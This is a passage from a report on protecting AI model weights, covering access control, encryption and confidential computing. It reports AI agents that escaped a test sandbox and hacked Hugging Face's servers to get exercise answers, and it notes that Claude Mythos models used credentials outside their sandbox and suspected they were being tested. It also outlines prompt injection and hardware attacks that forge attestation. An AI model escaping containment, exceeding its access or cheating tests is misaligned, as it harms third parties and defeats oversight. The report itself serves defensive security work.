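In April 2026, people without permission used Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. This was a lesser loss than the LLaMA leak because the intruders reached the service and not the model file. In such a case the developer can still shut the intruders out, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

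### Intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI models gained deep access to Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, both with their usual refusals to attack systems reduced for the test. They escaped the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

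The AI agent got into Hugging Face through a program that processes datasets uploaded by users. It prepared a dataset whose settings made this program return files from its own machine, including passwords, and then run the agent's code. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

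They took far less from customers. They opened only five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected with the exercises, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. No other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had reported no evidence of tampering with public models and confirmed that the software the company distributes was clean.

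This was a real attack on a company that stores models, but no models are known to have been stolen. The agents wanted test answers, which may be the main reason they left the weights alone, so the incident doesn't show that the models were well protected. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Developers usually secure a model file to prevent theft, but here the concern was also what the model had done when authorized people ran it.

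Outsiders reached private weights at Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted those machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). On 9 November Fireworks confirmed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

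How much this harmed customers depends on whether "incomplete" meant a file with half its weights missing, which is close to useless, or a late checkpoint, which is nearly a finished model. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report, describes the weights as unfinished, which fits a checkpoint better.

The thieves probably wanted access to running models rather than copies of the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig reports that Google investigators have seen such schemes run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A working token is more convenient for these criminals than a copy of the weights, because they would have to find hardware to run a copy, while a token lets them use someone else's.

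### What surveys and incident reports miss

There is little survey evidence on how many organisations restrict access to their models. The most quoted figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% therefore describes fewer than 80 organisations, all of which had already had an AI-related breach, so it cannot be used to estimate how many organisations in general leave their models unprotected. It also covers the use of AI applications, not only the storage of model files. Measuring how much access controls help would require the same figure for organisations that avoided an AI-related breach.

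A further 8% in the same survey did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems. This is plausible because copying a model breaks nothing, and someone using a stolen login looks much like the employee it belongs to. Hawkins and Thompson found few published rules that security teams could use to detect misuse of the platforms they tested. Detection is even harder in open registries, where Oliveira and Fiser list missing access logs as a common fault. Without logs, the owner may have no way of finding out who has downloaded a model.

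The public learned about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody published the files. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would have kept its copy private, and a company that noticed the theft might have said nothing. The known cases therefore overrepresent leakers who wanted attention and companies that chose or were required to disclose.

Counts of exposed models include some that nobody would want to steal. Some of the 1,453 models in open registries may have been free ones that a developer packed into an image for convenience. Nobody can tell from such a count how many models were stolen, or even how many valuable ones were at risk.

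Early statements about an incident can also be wrong. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, notes that when Fireworks first notified its customers in October, it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. It took about a month to establish that intruders had reached both, and the investigation was still going on in November.

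## Deciding who may read and who may write

Many of the intruders and testers in these cases used permissions that somebody had granted, often for another purpose. An organisation can close most of these routes by working out which people and programs need each copy of a model and withdrawing access from the rest.

In this fictional example, a payments company with 200 staff uses a 4 MB neural network to score each card payment for fraud before approving it. Five data scientists train the model and release a new version twice a month, and four inference servers run it. The files are in a storage bucket that the company opened to its "analytics" group three years ago. The group now has 46 members, and any of them can copy, replace or delete the model.

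### Finding every copy

An administrator starts by hashing each published version and searching the company's storage for matches. This finds renamed copies but misses any that someone has compressed, saved in another format or packed inside a container image, and a 4 MB file is too small to stand out by its size. So the administrator also checks the download records and asks the data scientists which copies they have, promising that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

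| Where the copies are | Number found | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Release bucket | 72 versions | Keeps the last 24 and retires the rest |
| Training storage | 310 checkpoints | Keeps those from the last two runs |
| Inference servers | 4 | Keeps them |
| Container images | 11 | Rebuilds the images without the weights |
| Laptops | 6 | Deletes them |
| Emails and chat messages | 3 | Deletes them |
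| A former consultant's account | 1 | Asks for written confirmation of deletion |
| Nightly backups | 90 nights | Lets them expire |

RAND's 2026 list of controls for model weights calls for a central inventory of models in production, which would leave out the laptops and the old checkpoints. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires an inventory of all assets and how they depend on one another. For the fraud model, this inventory would include the small file that scales each input. Someone who edited that file to make every payment look ten times smaller could lower the fraud scores without changing the weights.

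### An owner and a classification

The NCSC suggests that a model's owner should ideally be someone who helped create it. The company chooses its lead data scientist, who decides on access requests, checks the list of permissions and arranges for old versions to be retired. The owner also records each version's hash, training data, purpose and limitations. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has released Bailo, a free tool for keeping such records in searchable form.

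The security staff remain responsible for a model's security even when the model has an owner. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies from five countries, recommends that the person accountable for an organisation's overall security also be accountable for the security of its AI systems. At the payments company, this is the head of IT.

The owner then gives the model two ratings, one for the harm someone could do by reading it and one for the harm they could do by changing it. The fraud model rates high on both. It was trained on customers' card payments, which only the data scientists and the fraud team may see. A fraudster with a copy could adjust a planned purchase until it scored as safe, and one who could alter the file could make the model ignore a particular shop.

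The company also has a model that sorts support emails by topic, trained on invented examples. Reading it would do little harm, so any employee may download it. But changing it could send complaints to the wrong team, so only a few people have write access. Rating each model separately limits the strict rules to the files that need them, and fits ETSI's requirement of "proportionate protections" where weights or training data could be confidential.

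### Who needs to do what

The company lists the people and programs that work with the fraud model and gives each only the access its work requires. In the table, a candidate is a trained model awaiting approval, and a published version is one the servers may use.

| Role | Read | Create | Replace | Approve | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Its own checkpoints | Checkpoints and candidates | Its own checkpoints | No | Its own checkpoints |
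| Release service | Approved candidates | Published versions | No | No | No |
| Inference service | The current version and one fallback | No | No | No | No |
| Data scientist | Candidates, inside the development environment | Only by starting a training run | No | A colleague's candidate, together with the fraud manager | No |
| Auditor | Logs and approval records, but no weights | No | No | No | No |
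| AI coding agent | A test model trained on invented payments | Test models | Test models | No | Test models |

Nobody can replace a published version. When one reaches the end of its life, an administrator deletes it at the owner's request.

The table covers only direct access. The training pipeline turns code and data into a model, so anyone who can change the training script can change the model. A colleague has to review each change to the script before the pipeline runs it. The people who label the data can also influence the model. If one fraud analyst marked all of a friend's stolen-card purchases as genuine, the next model might learn to let such purchases through. NCSC advises organisations that cannot vet their labellers to split the data so that no labeller sees all of it.

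The US standards agency NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computers. This advice comes from a draft on predictive AI, the category that includes fraud scoring. If the company's training pipeline and inference servers shared an account, that account would need the permissions of both, and the log could not show which of them had opened a file.

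NSA and its partners recommend basing permissions on a person's role or, preferably, on attributes, which can include the device and the time as well as the role. The company lets data scientists open candidates only from company laptops, so a stolen password does not work on a stranger's machine.

### Training a version and releasing it

A training pipeline is a poor choice for releasing models. It runs code that changes every week, uses libraries from many outside developers and reads large amounts of data. If it could also publish models, an intruder who compromised any of these could release an altered model to every customer. The data scientist who trained the model is also a poor choice. Even an honest one may be too attached to weeks of work to notice a serious fault, such as the new version declining every payment from Portugal.

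At the payments company, a release therefore goes through these steps.

1. The pipeline trains a candidate and records its hash, the version of the code and the data it used.
2. A data scientist who did not start the run tests the candidate and reviews that record.
3. The fraud manager checks the results on recent payments.
4. Both approve the candidate's hash.
5. The release service confirms that it has two approvals for that exact file, signs the file and copies it to the release bucket under a new version number.

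The NSA and its partners recommend two-person control for all access to model weights, so nobody can reach them alone. They wrote mainly for organisations in "high-threat, high-value environments". The payments company applies the rule only to releases and permission changes, because requiring two people every time a data scientist opened a candidate model would nearly stop the work.

Published versions should be unchangeable. NCSC points out that models and datasets change so often that malicious changes are hard to tell from legitimate updates. If the company never edits a published file, any edit is a sign of trouble. The company can also go back to an earlier version knowing it is the one people tested. When a customer complains about a payment declined in March, staff can rerun the model that declined it.

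Cloud storage services usually offer a write-once setting that prevents users, and sometimes administrators, from altering or deleting a file for a fixed period. The company sets this period to one year. Keeping 24 versions takes 96 MB. A developer with a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 34 TB for the same number, so might keep fewer.

The servers still need to know which version to load, so the company keeps a small record that names the current one. That record has to change with every release, but an attacker who could edit it could carry out a rollback attack, so only the release service can write to it.

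### Credentials that expire

A program has to prove its identity before it can use its permissions. The simplest way is to give it a permanent key, usually in a settings file. Anyone who copies the key can sign in from anywhere until somebody cancels it. The Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models was broadly this kind of key.

With short-lived credentials, the program has no permanent key that could leak. The cloud platform identifies the machine running the program and gives it a token that works for, say, an hour, then replaces the token automatically. If an engineer accidentally publishes a log file containing a token and a stranger finds it six months later, the token will have expired long before.

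Token expiry helps much more with leaked credentials than with a live break-in. An intruder who is still on the machine can keep requesting new tokens, and can copy a 4 MB model over a 100-megabit connection in about a third of a second.

### AI agents as users

The data scientists use an AI coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands. It is easiest to run the agent under a data scientist's own login. The agent can then do anything that person can do, including approve a colleague's model, and the log cannot show which of them acted.

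NIST explicitly applies the principle of least privilege to AI agents. It also expects the permissions of a program acting on someone's behalf to change over a model's life. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and to assess the risks.

Recent tests show why good behaviour by the agent is not enough. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

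That is a large improvement, but even a small risk adds up with repetition. If an agent met 100 situations as tempting as those in the test, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a breach, the probability of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary work probably presents such situations far less often, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

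Most companies cannot use Mythos freely. Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version, uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology tasks. Those safeguards block requests such as writing an attack program, but a company should not count on them to stop an agent from opening a file its login can access.

The payments company gives its agent its own identity, which the log records with the name of the person who started the task. The agent works on a copy of the code, with a test model trained on invented payments, and its token expires when the task ends. The agent has no access to the release bucket. If a task requires the real model's scores for certain payments, a data scientist runs the query and gives the agent the results.

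The agent can still affect the model through the code it writes, because the pipeline will run that code. Even if no one at the company means harm, an outsider might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. The rule that a colleague reviews training code therefore also applies to the agent's code, and the data scientist who assigned the task does not count as that colleague.

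### Logging, reviewing and revoking

The access log for the release bucket records who opened or changed which file, when, from which machine, and whether the system allowed it. Cloud services often don't log reads until the customer turns that setting on, so the company checks the setting first.

A small, regular log is easy to monitor. Each of the four servers loads the model when it restarts every night and when a new version comes out, which makes about 1,550 reads a year. The release service adds a few more lines twice a month. The company can set an alert for anything else, such as a person opening a published version or a server's identity signing in from an unfamiliar address. Refused attempts should trigger an alert too. An inference server does not need to write to the bucket, so if one tries, either its settings are wrong or someone has broken into it.

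Logs are of little use if an intruder can edit them. The NSA and its partners recommend backup storage that nobody can change, especially for logs. The company sends its log to a separate account, where the auditor can read it but the administrators of the model bucket cannot alter it. It keeps the log for at least a year because investigators often need records from months earlier.

Every three months, the owner reviews a list of the people and programs with access and when each last used it. Any person or program that hasn't used its access for 90 days loses it, as does anyone who has moved to another job in the company. When someone leaves the company, an administrator closes their account the same day and cancels any keys they created for programs. These keys are easy to forget because the programs keep running.

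The first review removes the 46-member analytics group from the access list. Two of its members turn out to need the model's scores for a monthly report, so they get the scores without access to the model files.

The company also needs a way to cut access in an emergency. NSA and its partners recommend being able to block a suspect user immediately, or to disconnect all incoming connections to a model. The company therefore needs to decide in advance how to handle payments while its fraud model is disconnected. It keeps a short set of fixed rules for this, such as declining foreign purchases above a certain amount.

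### Three ways to test the scheme

Suppose malware on a data scientist's laptop steals the token from a live session. Under the old arrangement, the thief could have replaced the model within minutes. Now the thief can see candidate models but cannot publish one, because a release needs two people and training code needs a colleague's review.

The thief may still get something valuable, because the latest candidate is often nearly identical to the version in use. The development environment can prevent copying by letting people run a model but not download the file. The token also expires within hours. To sign in again, the thief would need the data scientist's hardware security key, a small device that proves the user is present.

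An attacker would gain much more from an administrator's laptop, since an administrator can change the permissions. NSA and its partners recommend that administrators use dedicated computers for administrative work. At the payments company, the two administrators each have a separate account for this work and must confirm each other's permission changes.

An intruder on a compromised inference server can copy the current model, and no permission scheme can prevent this because the server has to read the model. The intruder can also see the payments passing through the server, but cannot change the file that the other three servers load, or reach the training data or the company's other models. In Palo Alto Networks' test on Vertex AI, by contrast, one machine's identity had permission to read every model deployed in the project.

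A dishonest data scientist could steal the model, since data scientists already have permission to open candidates. The log may help identify the thief afterwards, and knowing about it may deter some people. Sabotage is harder than theft because only the pipeline creates candidates. The data scientist cannot upload a file made at home and would have to introduce a backdoor through code or data that a colleague may examine. But a careful backdoor could pass both the review and the tests, and two employees working together could approve almost anything.

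### Retiring a model

A retired model still contains what it learned from customers' payments, and a fraudster could study it to learn how the current model probably works. Deleting the file from the release bucket is only one of several steps needed to remove it.

The company first points the servers to the newer version and removes all read access to the old one. If nothing breaks for two weeks, an administrator deletes the file from the bucket once any write-once period has ended. Many storage services keep hidden earlier copies of deleted files, which the administrator must delete separately. The administrator then checks the inventory for container images, checkpoints and compressed copies, and repeats the search by hash. The company keeps the registry entry, with the deletion date, so that it can later show what it ran and when.

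Backups are more awkward, because removing one file from 90 nightly sets is slow and risks damaging the rest, so the company lets the backups expire instead. If the last backup containing the model dates from 1 March, it expires on 30 May. Until then, anyone who restores a backup may bring the model back, so the administrator keeps a list of deleted files and applies it after every restore. A quicker method is to encrypt each version with its own key and delete a version by destroying its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

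The consultant can confirm in writing that they have deleted their copy of the file, but the company has no way to check. Deletion also does not affect models trained from the old weights, and these models may contain some of the same information.

NSA and its partners call for "irretrievable deletion" of temporary models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them, and for a protected archive of every release. A company can do both by deleting working copies as soon as the job ends and keeping published versions for a set time.

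ETSI also requires whoever controls the training data to take part in decommissioning a model. At the payments company, that person is the data protection officer, who may know of a legal reason to delete the model sooner or keep it longer. The same requirement applies when a company transfers a model to another organisation or shares ownership of it.

### How official advice compares

The main guidance documents agree on the basics but omit different things. RAND (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. The table uses SL2, which is meant to stop most professional hackers who are not making a special effort against one target.

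| Guidance | Access to weights | Logs | Disposal of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024 | Least privilege in the training environment; two-person controls where necessary | Log and monitor access and changes | Record a recommended method for each model |
| NSA and partners, 2024 | Two-person control; separate administrators | Keep logs on unchangeable storage | Irretrievable deletion |
| RAND, SL2, 2024 | Hardware security keys; weights on servers only | Log all sensitive interactions; monitor copies | None listed |
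| ETSI, 2025 | Separate development environments with least privilege | Log the actions of systems and users | Secure deletion, with the data's custodians involved |
| NIST draft, 2026 | A separate identity for each pipeline, service and agent | Event logging proposed | None listed |
| RAND control list, 2026 | Limits by role and privilege; weights on servers only | None among its 19 weight controls | None among its 19 weight controls |

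SL1 is a sensible starting point for a company that has done nothing. Its measures for accounts include multifactor authentication (proof of identity beyond the password), a single company-wide login and limits on sharing accounts. RAND considers SL1 sufficient only against trivial attackers. RAND advises organisations at this level to buy established security products, because home-made ones tend to add more weaknesses than they remove.

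SL2 adds most of the measures the payments company has taken. It requires firms to keep weights only on servers, never send them over public or unencrypted connections, and keep encryption keys in a dedicated system. RAND considers it critical to gather all copies onto a few monitored systems, since many other protections depend on that. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. However, SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks at that level, so a firm that stopped at SL2 would be relying on its staff to be honest. The company's rule on two approvals therefore goes beyond SL2.

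The 2026 RAND list states the purpose of each control, which helps a security team explain why, for instance, weights should not be on a laptop. RAND's shorter version for the deployment stage has only six controls for weights, and none covers logging. A company that used either list alone could restrict access well and still be unable to tell who had copied the model.

ETSI's document is the only formal standard in the table, and most of it is written as requirements. Unlike the others, it restricts non-public training data to the training and development environments. The fraud model's servers therefore should not hold the payment history the model was trained on.

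NIST's work is the most relevant to companies with small predictive models, but it is running late. In its January 2026 outline, NIST promised full drafts for public comment by the end of June. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the outline as the latest draft. The project's name used to refer to "AI systems", but a September executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. NIST also plans separate documents on AI agents and for AI developers, and intends to finish the series in 2027. In the meantime, it refers developers of generative AI to SP 800-218A, which it says identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security.

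### What the restrictions cost

The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed most about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary. The dispute matters for a laboratory where hundreds of researchers work on one model, but the payments company has five data scientists, so it can meet the strict standard without keeping any of them from their work.

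For a small company, the main burden is waiting for permission. Two approvers who each spend 20 minutes per release on 24 releases a year use 16 hours in total. But if each of the five data scientists needed special permission twice a week and waited four hours each time, they would wait 40 hours a week in total. They would fill some of that time with other work, but they would also start keeping copies on their laptops to avoid asking again.

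Informal copies undo much of the scheme because they have no log, expiry date or owner. They can also bring lasting problems into the product. NCSC warns that starting development in a less secure environment can create weaknesses that are hard to remove later.

The company therefore makes the permitted way of getting access the quickest. Data scientists have standing access to a shared workspace where candidate models and test data are already loaded. For anything unusual, such as opening an old published version, they enter a reason and automatically get access for eight hours, and the owner receives a message. Only releases, permission changes and copies leaving the company need advance approval.

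In an emergency, such as a new version declining every payment at three in the morning, engineers need a way to change versions without waking two approvers. When the approvers approve a release, they therefore also name an earlier version as its fallback. The engineer on call can switch to that version without further approval, and the release service issues it under a new number.

The owner repeats the search for stray copies at each quarterly review. If new copies keep turning up on the same team's laptops, the owner asks what its members were trying to do and why they could not do it in the workspace.

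## Encryption, keys and the hardware that uses them

Permissions protect a model only from people who go through the system that enforces them. Someone who pulls a disk out of a machine or finds an old backup can read the files without signing in. Encryption protects against both by scrambling the file so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a secret number. The owner then has to guard the key, but it is much smaller than the model and can stay in one place.

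### From encrypted file to working model

The note-taking company described earlier has a 16 GB model in a storage bucket and twenty inference servers. It could encrypt the model as follows.

1. The program that publishes new versions creates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and encrypts the model's files with it.
2. The program sends the data key to a key management system, a service that holds keys and decides who may use them. This system encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves it, and returns the result.
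3. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted model and erases the plain one.
4. When an inference server starts, it downloads both, signs in to the key management system with its service identity and requests the data key.
5. The key management system checks that this identity has permission, records the request and returns the unlocked data key.
6. The server decrypts the model, and the weights appear in its memory in plain form.

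With two keys, the key management system handles only 32 bytes per model instead of the full 16 GB. If the company wants to replace the master key, it re-encrypts a few data keys and doesn't have to re-encrypt the models. Encryption is also fast enough that speed is no reason to skip it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the limit for one processor core at about 13.9 GB a second with a common encryption method. At that rate the note-taking model takes just over a second and Kimi K3 takes less than two minutes, so the disk is more likely to cause a delay.

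The arrangement also means that a thief needs two permissions, one to read the bucket and one to use the key. If different administrators control these, neither can take the model alone. The key management system logs the unlocking, which gives the company another record to watch, but the log does not show what a server did with the weights afterwards.

Encryption makes the company depend on the key management system. The company's servers can't restart while that system is down, and if somebody deletes the master key, every model encrypted under it is lost, including the backups. Cloud providers therefore usually delay such deletions by a week or more.

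Files also need protection while they move. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts a connection and lets each side check who is at the other end. The model is already encrypted when it leaves the bucket, so an eavesdropper could not read it, but the unlocked data key must also travel over a protected connection.

### Which thefts encryption stops

Most cloud storage encrypts every file automatically, so almost any company can truthfully say that its models are encrypted. But the storage service also decrypts the files automatically for anyone whose request it accepts, so this encryption protects against much less than a separate data key does.

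| What happens | Automatic storage encryption | Separate data key and key management system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a disk from the data centre | Stops the theft | Stops the theft |
| Someone opens the bucket to the public by mistake | No help | Stops the theft |
| An intruder copies the bucket with a stolen login | No help | Stops the theft, unless the login can also unlock the key |
| An engineer leaves with a decrypted copy | No help | No help |
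| An intruder acts as the inference service | No help | No help |
| Someone reads the memory of a running server | No help | No help |

The inference service must decrypt the model to run it, so anyone who takes over the service's identity can decrypt the model too. In the Vertex AI test by Palo Alto Networks, encrypting the models would not have protected them if the compromised machine's identity had also been allowed to use the keys.

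### Confidential computing and attestation

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a control program called the hypervisor. Asad and Grunseid explain that during ordinary use, a model's weights sit unencrypted in the server's memory, where the hypervisor, the main operating system or someone with physical access can read them.

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's own administrators. In Intel's version (TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP), the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. NVIDIA's recent accelerators have a matching mode that also encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerator.

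The key management system still has to verify that a request comes from such a machine. It does this through attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the machine and its software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes AMD's procedure. A small separate processor inside the chip computes a hash, called a measurement, of everything in the virtual machine's memory at launch. On request, this processor signs a report containing the measurement, the virtual machine's settings and the version of the chip's firmware, using a key unique to that chip.

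The model's owner, or a key management system acting for the owner, then checks the report. This involves following a chain of certificates from the signature back to AMD, which shows that the chip is genuine, and comparing the measurement with a list of approved software. If the model runs on an accelerator, the owner or system also checks a similar report from the accelerator. The owner or system releases the data key only if every check passes.

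An intruder who steals the inference service's token and uses it from a laptop gets no key, because the laptop can't produce a valid report. If the intruder instead modifies the server's software to copy the weights out, the measurement changes and the server's next start fails. An administrator at the cloud provider who reads the server's memory sees only encrypted data.

The attestation report describes the software only at launch, so it does not cover later intrusions. Someone who exploits a bug in the approved serving program while it is running gains access to the protected memory that holds the weights. Keeping that program small and leaving out conveniences such as remote login helps reduce this risk.

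### What it costs in speed

Recent measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both report tests of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. Asad and Grunseid tested its successor, the B200.

| Test | Lost output | Measured by |
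|---|---|---|
| H100, language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200s, well-configured software | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, whereas the table uses the normal speed. Users of their two models also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first word of an answer.

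Most of the variation on the B200 comes from software. Encrypting the data takes little time, but sending one instruction to the accelerator took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One model needed about 185 instructions for each step of its output, so a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51 and output fell by a third. Software that bundles the instructions and lets the accelerator keep working while results are copied back removed nearly all of the loss on a single accelerator. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it.

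The note-taking company's twenty servers cost $44,000 a month, at $2,200 for each accelerator. If they were always busy, making up for a 3% loss would cost about $1,400 a month, and a 35% loss about $24,000. A lightly used service might need no extra machines. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 16 GB to an accelerator would take 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3 at each start.

Asad and Grunseid, who report the lowest figures, work for a company called Confidential.ai and so have an interest in the technology. Their method was fair, since they compared the same machine with the protection on and off, but they assumed the protection was secure.

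### From promising to available

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study agreed that confidential computing was promising but not ready for production. Google Cloud now rents out confidential virtual machines with an H100, which Wang and colleagues used. The B200 extends the protection to models spread across eight accelerators in one machine. Some models need several machines, and Asad and Grunseid consider traffic between machines harder to protect without a large slowdown, though they did not measure it.

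Meta is the clearest example of a large AI developer using the technology. Its Private Processing system for WhatsApp runs AI features on people's messages in protected machines, so that Meta can't read them. The system protects users' data, so it is little evidence of whether Meta would trust the same hardware with its most valuable weights.

The system has also had a problem with attestation. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on "attested TLS", which combines a hardware report with an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker could divert a connection so that the user checked a report from a genuine machine but sent data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system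 and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for models that leave their developer's servers. It is for developers whose customers insist on running the model on their own machines. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says it protects the model from the customer, whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

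The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, explains how the service checks a machine before releasing the data key. The service sends the customer's machine a random, single-use challenge, so nobody can reuse an old report. The machine returns a hardware report that includes the challenge and a public key created for this exchange. If the report satisfies the manifest, the service encrypts the data key with that public key, so someone who relays another machine's report should be unable to decrypt the data key. Sardar's results are a good reason to have outsiders test that step.

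Permission also expires unless the customer's machine renews it at set intervals. If it expires, the machine must stop serving the model and erase its key. If the note-taking company used the scheme for a hospital that ran its own servers, the company could refuse renewal when the contract ended.

Anyone can try the demonstration, but it uses no protected hardware. It runs the key service and the customer's side as one ordinary Python program, with made-up hardware reports and a placeholder key, and loads no model. In Siddique's run, it released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 public test cases also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator, as Pogorelec reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The tests show that the rules work as written. OPAQUE says it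 has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This is more relevant evidence, but it comes from the company itself.

Siddique acknowledges two other gaps. Approved software may still have a function that exports the weights, and the hardware will correctly report that this software is running. Also, a Python program marking a key as erased does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

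### Attacks on the hardware

All of these checks depend on secret keys inside the chips, and researchers have extracted such keys several times since 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* with a device that records data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The data is encrypted, but the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns repeat. The team used these patterns to work out a signing key from an Intel server with fully up-to-date security.

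With that key, they could sign a report for any machine. They used a report from somebody else's accelerator to pass NVIDIA's check while running programs on unprotected hardware. A thief who used this method on the note-taking company's key service would receive the data key on an unprotected machine.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe a newer device that drops some of a server's writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. The team used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. An attacker can install the device in minutes.

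Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what their trusted execution environments promise to protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Responding to two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) advised anyone relying on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically.

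This is a reasonable position for a large cloud provider's data centre, where a stranger would have to get past guards and an employee would risk their career. It is much less reassuring for the Weight Custody Manifest, where the customer owns the building and can open the server. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief made it. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure. A rented machine at a major provider could qualify, but a server in a customer's basement probably would not.

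Attacks that need only software are harder for the makers to dismiss, because confidential computing is supposed to resist a hostile hypervisor. *Mior* (2026) describes one such attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. While the server starts, the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so important memory protections never get set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory, or forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover protected data from traces left in an AMD processor's cache.

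Shen and Qin attacked the part of AMD's design that deals with old firmware. Each chip contains a root secret, which is hashed repeatedly to produce the signing key for each firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, the secret is hashed 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Hashing can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks into version 10 can't work out version 11's key. But on Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin used old firmware to extract the root secret, which gives the keys for every version. A server could then run vulnerable firmware and report that it was up to date. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. A cautious company would leave Milan off its list of accepted processors.

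All of these attackers need physical access or full control of the server beneath the virtual machine. In most known cases, the intruders had only a stolen login. Attestation protects against such intruders better than a key that anyone with the right token can unlock.

### Models on customers' devices

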